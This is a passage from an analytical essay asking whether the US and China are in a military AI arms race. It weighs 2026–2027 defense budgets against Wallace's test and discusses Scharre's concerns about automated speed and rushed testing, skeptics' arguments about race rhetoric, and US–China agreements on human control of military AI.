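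Even the smallest of the 2027 figures is more than four times what DAWG received in 2026, but all except the full request are tiny shares of the budget. Scharre's remark about the F-35 still fits. The Senate committee's bill has $14 billion for buying, maintaining and developing the aircraft, and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defenses combined. The full request would have given DAWG nearly four times as much as the Senate committee gives the F-35.

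None of these bills is law. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that temporary funding runs out on December 11 and that the most likely next step is another temporary measure, which would generally hold agencies at existing funding levels. Senator Mike Rounds expected that measure to last until February or March, and the White House wanted Congress to add extra defense money to it.

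The Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if the reconciliation bill failed, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). Such cuts would be better evidence of a change in priorities than a one-time windfall, because they would overcome the inertia that Scharre blames for keeping AI's share low. So far, though, they are only a possibility. Hegseth has also announced plans for a separate command for autonomous warfare, but the money to start it is supposed to come from the same doubtful bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

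Without reconciliation money, the total budget grows much less. An increase of 42 percent to $1.5 trillion implies a 2026 total of about $1.06 trillion. The regular request of $1.15 trillion is about 9 percent above that before adjusting for inflation, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. But the 2026 total included one-time money from an earlier reconciliation law, and without that money the increase in regular funding would be considerably larger. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its bill as the largest annual investment of regular funds in national defense in American history, adjusted for inflation. It also puts the defense budget at 3.22 percent of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

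Wallace's test also concerns outlays, the money a government spends, which can lag far behind what Congress approves. Almost a year after Congress passed the earlier reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money, according to the same statement. Even if the $350 billion package had passed, it would have raised spending over several years, so annual growth would have been well below 42 percent.

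### China and the cause of the growth

An arms race needs a second state whose spending is also growing abnormally. China's official defense budget rose 7.2 percent each year from 2023 to 2025. Outside analysts believe it leaves out a good deal of military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tries to include that spending, estimated China's total at $314 billion in 2024, up 7.0 percent after inflation. Both rates are above Wallace's norm of 4 to 5 percent and below the 10 percent that marks an arms race. If Congress had approved everything the administration asked for, only US spending would have surged.

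That could change, since arms races proceed by turns and China might answer a large American buildup with one of its own a year or two later. But China's steady spending growth in recent years looks more like a long-term modernization program than a reaction to particular American decisions. Wallace's definition excludes such programs, even when they are aimed at a rival.

The American increase has more than one cause. The Senate committee's list of adversaries puts China first, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the committee also says that military operations in 2026 showed how low American munitions stocks were, and its bill adds $47.2 billion for munitions, more than seven times the amount for drones and counter-drone systems. Rogers cited the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran as the reason for a smaller reconciliation bill. Money to replace missiles fired at Iran is not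 a response to China, although some of the new missiles would be useful against it. DAWG is more closely tied to the rivalry with China, since it grew out of a program designed largely for the Pacific. Even there, Ken Calvert, the chairman of the House defense subcommittee, justified his bill's spending on weapons and technology by citing "recent conflicts."

Scharre's conclusion still holds for the United States and China at the end of 2026 by Wallace's test. The two countries meet one of the four conditions because they watch each other closely, and they meet a second if their capabilities are comparable enough. They do not meet the condition of simultaneous abnormal growth, because China's spending is growing too slowly and Congress has not approved the American surge. The rivalry has caused some of the growth in spending, but the budgets do not show how much.

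It is harder to tell whether there is a race in military AI specifically, because neither country publishes a usable figure for its military spending on AI. Counting AI-guided drones would be a more direct test than adding up budgets, and would fit the definitions based on the growth of forces. But outsiders would find it difficult to count them, since a software update can enable an ordinary drone to find its own targets without changing its appearance or adding much to its cost.

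## The dangers that remain without an arms race

Paul Scharre thinks military AI can be dangerous even when spending on it is low. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he argues that states could seriously harm themselves and each other without ever meeting Wallace's test for an arms race. He thinks "security dilemma" describes their situation better than "arms race."

### How both sides can lose

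Charles Glaser has pointed out that political scientist Robert Jervis's standard 1978 definition of a security dilemma doesn't explain why it is bad to make other states less secure. A state may be glad that its rival is less secure, because that could deter the rival from attacking. The problem is mainly that the rival may arm in response, which could leave the first state no safer than before, or worse off. Even so, Glaser thinks arming is sometimes the rational choice, so calling a situation a security dilemma does not settle whether a state should compete.

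Scharre describes two ways both sides can lose. They can spend huge sums and end up with the same balance of power, which is the usual complaint about arms races. They can also make war worse, even without spending much. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. The gas increased soldiers' suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. Scharre thinks AI could do the same.

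### Competing on speed

Scharre worries first about speed. He thinks people and machines working together would make the best decisions, but machines working alone are faster. If one military lets its software attack targets without waiting for a person's approval, the other side's officers respond too late. They then automate too, even if they don't trust their software, which removes the first side's advantage and gives it a reason to automate further. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, raised this problem in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if its competitors fielded "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

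Militaries already accept machine control in a few narrow cases. Since the 1980s, crews on some warships have been able to switch the defense system to a mode in which it shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Scharre fears that this kind of control will spread from the defense of a single ship to whole fronts. Political leaders might then struggle to limit or end a war, because their forces would act faster than the leaders could give orders.

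He compares this to the stock market, where trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds. When prices start to fall, one program's sales can set off sales by others, causing a "flash crash" in which the market plunges before anyone understands why. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers," which halt trading when prices move too quickly. States at war have no regulator who could impose such a halt.

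The comparison has limits, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours. Missiles and aircraft take time to arrive, so a missile exchange would last hours, and even a very fast ground invasion would last days. A literal "flash war" is more plausible in cyberspace, where he expects people to lose control much sooner. For physical combat, he imagined small-scale swarms in 15 to 20 years and something like full machine-speed war in 30 or 40.

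That timetable may be too slow. Scharre expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons for the next five to ten years, but the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Russia and Ukraine both already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. They don't say how many, and using such drones is still far from automating an entire front.

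Scharre concedes that a competition in speed would resemble an arms race in the biological sense, in which species keep adapting to each other. If foxes become faster, the slowest rabbits die and later generations of rabbits run faster. The foxes then catch no more rabbits than before, but both species now need to be fast to survive. The biological sense has no threshold for spending or the number of weapons. Scharre calls it a useful way to think about automation in war, although it is not what security scholars traditionally mean by an arms race.

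### Cutting tests to save time

His other worry is a "race to the bottom on safety," in which militaries cut testing short to field AI systems before their rivals do. Machine learning software can fail in ways that older testing methods don't catch. Militaries also tolerate more risk than most organizations. From 2006 to 2020, accidents caused nearly a third of all deaths among American service members.

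Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. A rotor that descends too quickly can sink into its own turbulent air and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. The program planned 103 tests of this hazard but carried out only 33, and government investigators attributed the reduction to "schedule pressures." In April 2000 an Osprey crashed after entering vortex ring state, killing 19 service members. Four crashes during the aircraft's development killed 30 people in all.

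The case shows that haste can cut testing and that people can die as a result, but not that rivalry between states causes the haste. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, not fear that another country would build a tiltrotor first. Scharre infers that foreign competition would add to existing pressures inside a military. This is plausible, and the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum, which treats slow testing rules as "blockers," is more direct evidence for it than the Osprey. But nobody has yet traced an accident with a military AI system to a rush to beat a rival.

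### If the dangers are real, why fight over the name?

Someone who believes in the arms race could accept everything above and see little left to dispute. Scharre agrees that rivals are responding to each other, that the competition may leave them all worse off, and that they may find it hard to stop. Most people who warn of an AI arms race mean roughly this, and few are thinking of how fast military budgets grow. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that there was potential for "an arms race in speed."

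The skeptics reply that the name matters because it changes what governments do. Two years before his critique, Scharre argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Killer Apps* (2019) that the perception of a race could lead every country to rush out unsafe systems, and that this, rather than falling behind, was the real danger. In 2021 he advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" for that reason. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding raised a similar concern in 2018 when they warned against zero-sum thinking.

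This reply is a claim about the effects of repeating the label "arms race", and it can be wrong even if the label is inaccurate. Repeating the label could also be dangerous even if it is accurate.

### Arbel and Tokson on the race with no finish

Arbel and Tokson make the fullest recent case against the race metaphor. They first object that a race has a finish line and competition in AI does not. The space race, for example, effectively ended when Americans landed on the Moon. A country could secure a permanent military lead in AI only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission. They think that politicians who talk of winning should say so if they mean one of these.

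The lack of a finish line is a reason to object to the word "race" but not to the term "arms race," because the nuclear arms race had no finish line either. Washington and Moscow kept building warheads for decades, and neither could have built enough to end the competition. Critics of arms races have long objected to this lack of an end, among other things. CEPA recounts that the term became pejorative for some because it implied mindless competition and wasted money.

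The race might have a finish line after all if AI became able to improve itself and the first country to achieve this gained a permanent lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the lead would last, because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let other countries catch up. Their argument depends heavily on that forecast, which nobody can yet test.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks, so a country that speeds up may speed up its rival too. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold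 more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own. They admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

If they are right, racing for a lead in AI models gains a state less than politicians suppose. An arms race would then be a poor investment but no less likely, since states have often spent heavily on advantages that their rivals soon matched.

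Finally, they argue that talk of a race can create one. They call the race a "hyperstition," a belief that comes true because people act on it. American leaders say they are racing and invest accordingly. Chinese leaders take the investment as a sign of hostile intent and invest more themselves. American leaders then cite the Chinese investment as proof that they were right.

The first half of this story has some support. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that the idea of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, comes mostly from the United States. They see no clear public sign that China is trying to build it first, but warn that China may feel compelled to try if the idea takes hold. But they study superintelligence, and a country could ignore that goal while building AI-guided drones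 as fast as it can.

For military AI, the interest that Chinese defense writers took after the Third Offset announcement is better evidence, since it suggests that American words mattered. But the writers were reacting to a strategy, and they might have reacted the same way if no American had ever said "arms race."

The argument is also awkward for skeptics. If talk of an arms race does create one, as Arbel and Tokson warn, then the claim in their title that there is no arms race will eventually become false.

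### Have the words changed any decisions?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds that people use the arms race metaphor to argue against regulation, leaving aside whether the metaphor is accurate. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice." He thinks this trade is bad even for national security, because the resulting lead lasts only months and the dangerous capabilities spread to everyone.

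Abiri has plenty of evidence that officials and companies invoke the race. A Republican congressman told a House hearing in 2025 that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI and Google both appealed to national security when they asked Washington to override state AI laws. President Trump has since invoked the race too. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

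There is much less evidence that talk of a race has changed a decision. A politician who dislikes regulation, or a company that has to comply with it, would probably oppose it even without a foreign rival to cite. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that the race may give AI companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If it is only an alibi, removing it would change how politicians and companies justify their positions but not the resulting policy.

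The decisions on record point in different directions:

- In 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order, saying that its requirements threatened American technological leadership. This fits Abiri's account, but Trump also called them "onerous," which may have been reason enough.
- Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose the race without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but Congress never enacted it.
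- China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, while keeping strict controls on content. Abiri suggests that fear of falling behind played a part, but acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives.
- Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling AI chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

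All four concern mostly civilian AI. The best military example is Hegseth's memorandum, in which he gives the race as a reason for his orders. It can't show what he would have ordered if he had thought there was no race, and he may have wanted to cut the Pentagon's rules anyway. Testing the skeptics' claim would take internal records, or a comparison of similar programs whose managers did and did not believe they were racing. Neither Scharre nor Abiri offers either. The claim that race talk makes governments careless is plausible, and prudence may justify acting on it, but so far the evidence for it is limited.

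### Slow bureaucracies

Race talk may also help officials overcome years of habit in a large military, since a rival is one of the few things that gets its attention. Scharre finds it understandable that people trying to speed up a "sclerotic bureaucracy" don't want to describe AI as immature or unreliable. He estimates that the American military is five or ten years behind the best AI, and if he is right, telling it to hurry is reasonable advice.

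He answers that a slow bureaucracy can still be reckless. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top buyer of equipment, later called that decision "acquisition malpractice."

Calls for speed should therefore specify which steps to speed up, because a program manager told only to hurry would not know which to choose. Contracts, access to data and the supply of computing power could all move faster without making a weapon less safe. Cutting the tests would also save time, and it may be the easiest cut to make because the harm appears only when something goes wrong.

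### What Scharre would do

Scharre does not want the United States to stop competing, but his first recommendation is that it test its own systems better. A 2019 study by the research organization RAND found that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close to ensuring" that AI applications were safe and worked well. Scharre wants more money for testing, attention from senior leaders, and trials under realistic conditions before a system reaches the field.

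He also wants governments to be open about how they test, though not about every technical detail. Rivals may doubt a state's claim that it cares about safety, but they have some reason to believe it if the state pays for test ranges and safety research. That might ease their fear of falling behind if they are cautious.

Finally, he proposes confidence-building measures, agreed steps such as joint declarations and codes of conduct that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Governments have made some progress on these. Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had said "whoever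 wins AI wins", so race talk does not always prevent cooperation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents went further in November, agreeing that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this will work. As Bessent described it, the agreement would do little about Scharre's worry over speed, because a president could approve the start of an operation and leave thousands of later decisions to machines.

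Such promises are also hard to check, as Ferguson argues, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this matters less when a state would keep the promise anyway. The United States gave up biological weapons and would not want them back even if others cheated, because the risk of harming itself is too great. A state also has reason to keep a promise to test its weapons, since its military is better off with weapons that work whether or not its rival tests its own. Limits on speed lack this advantage, because a military that slows down alone may lose. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but admits he doesn't know how to impose one.
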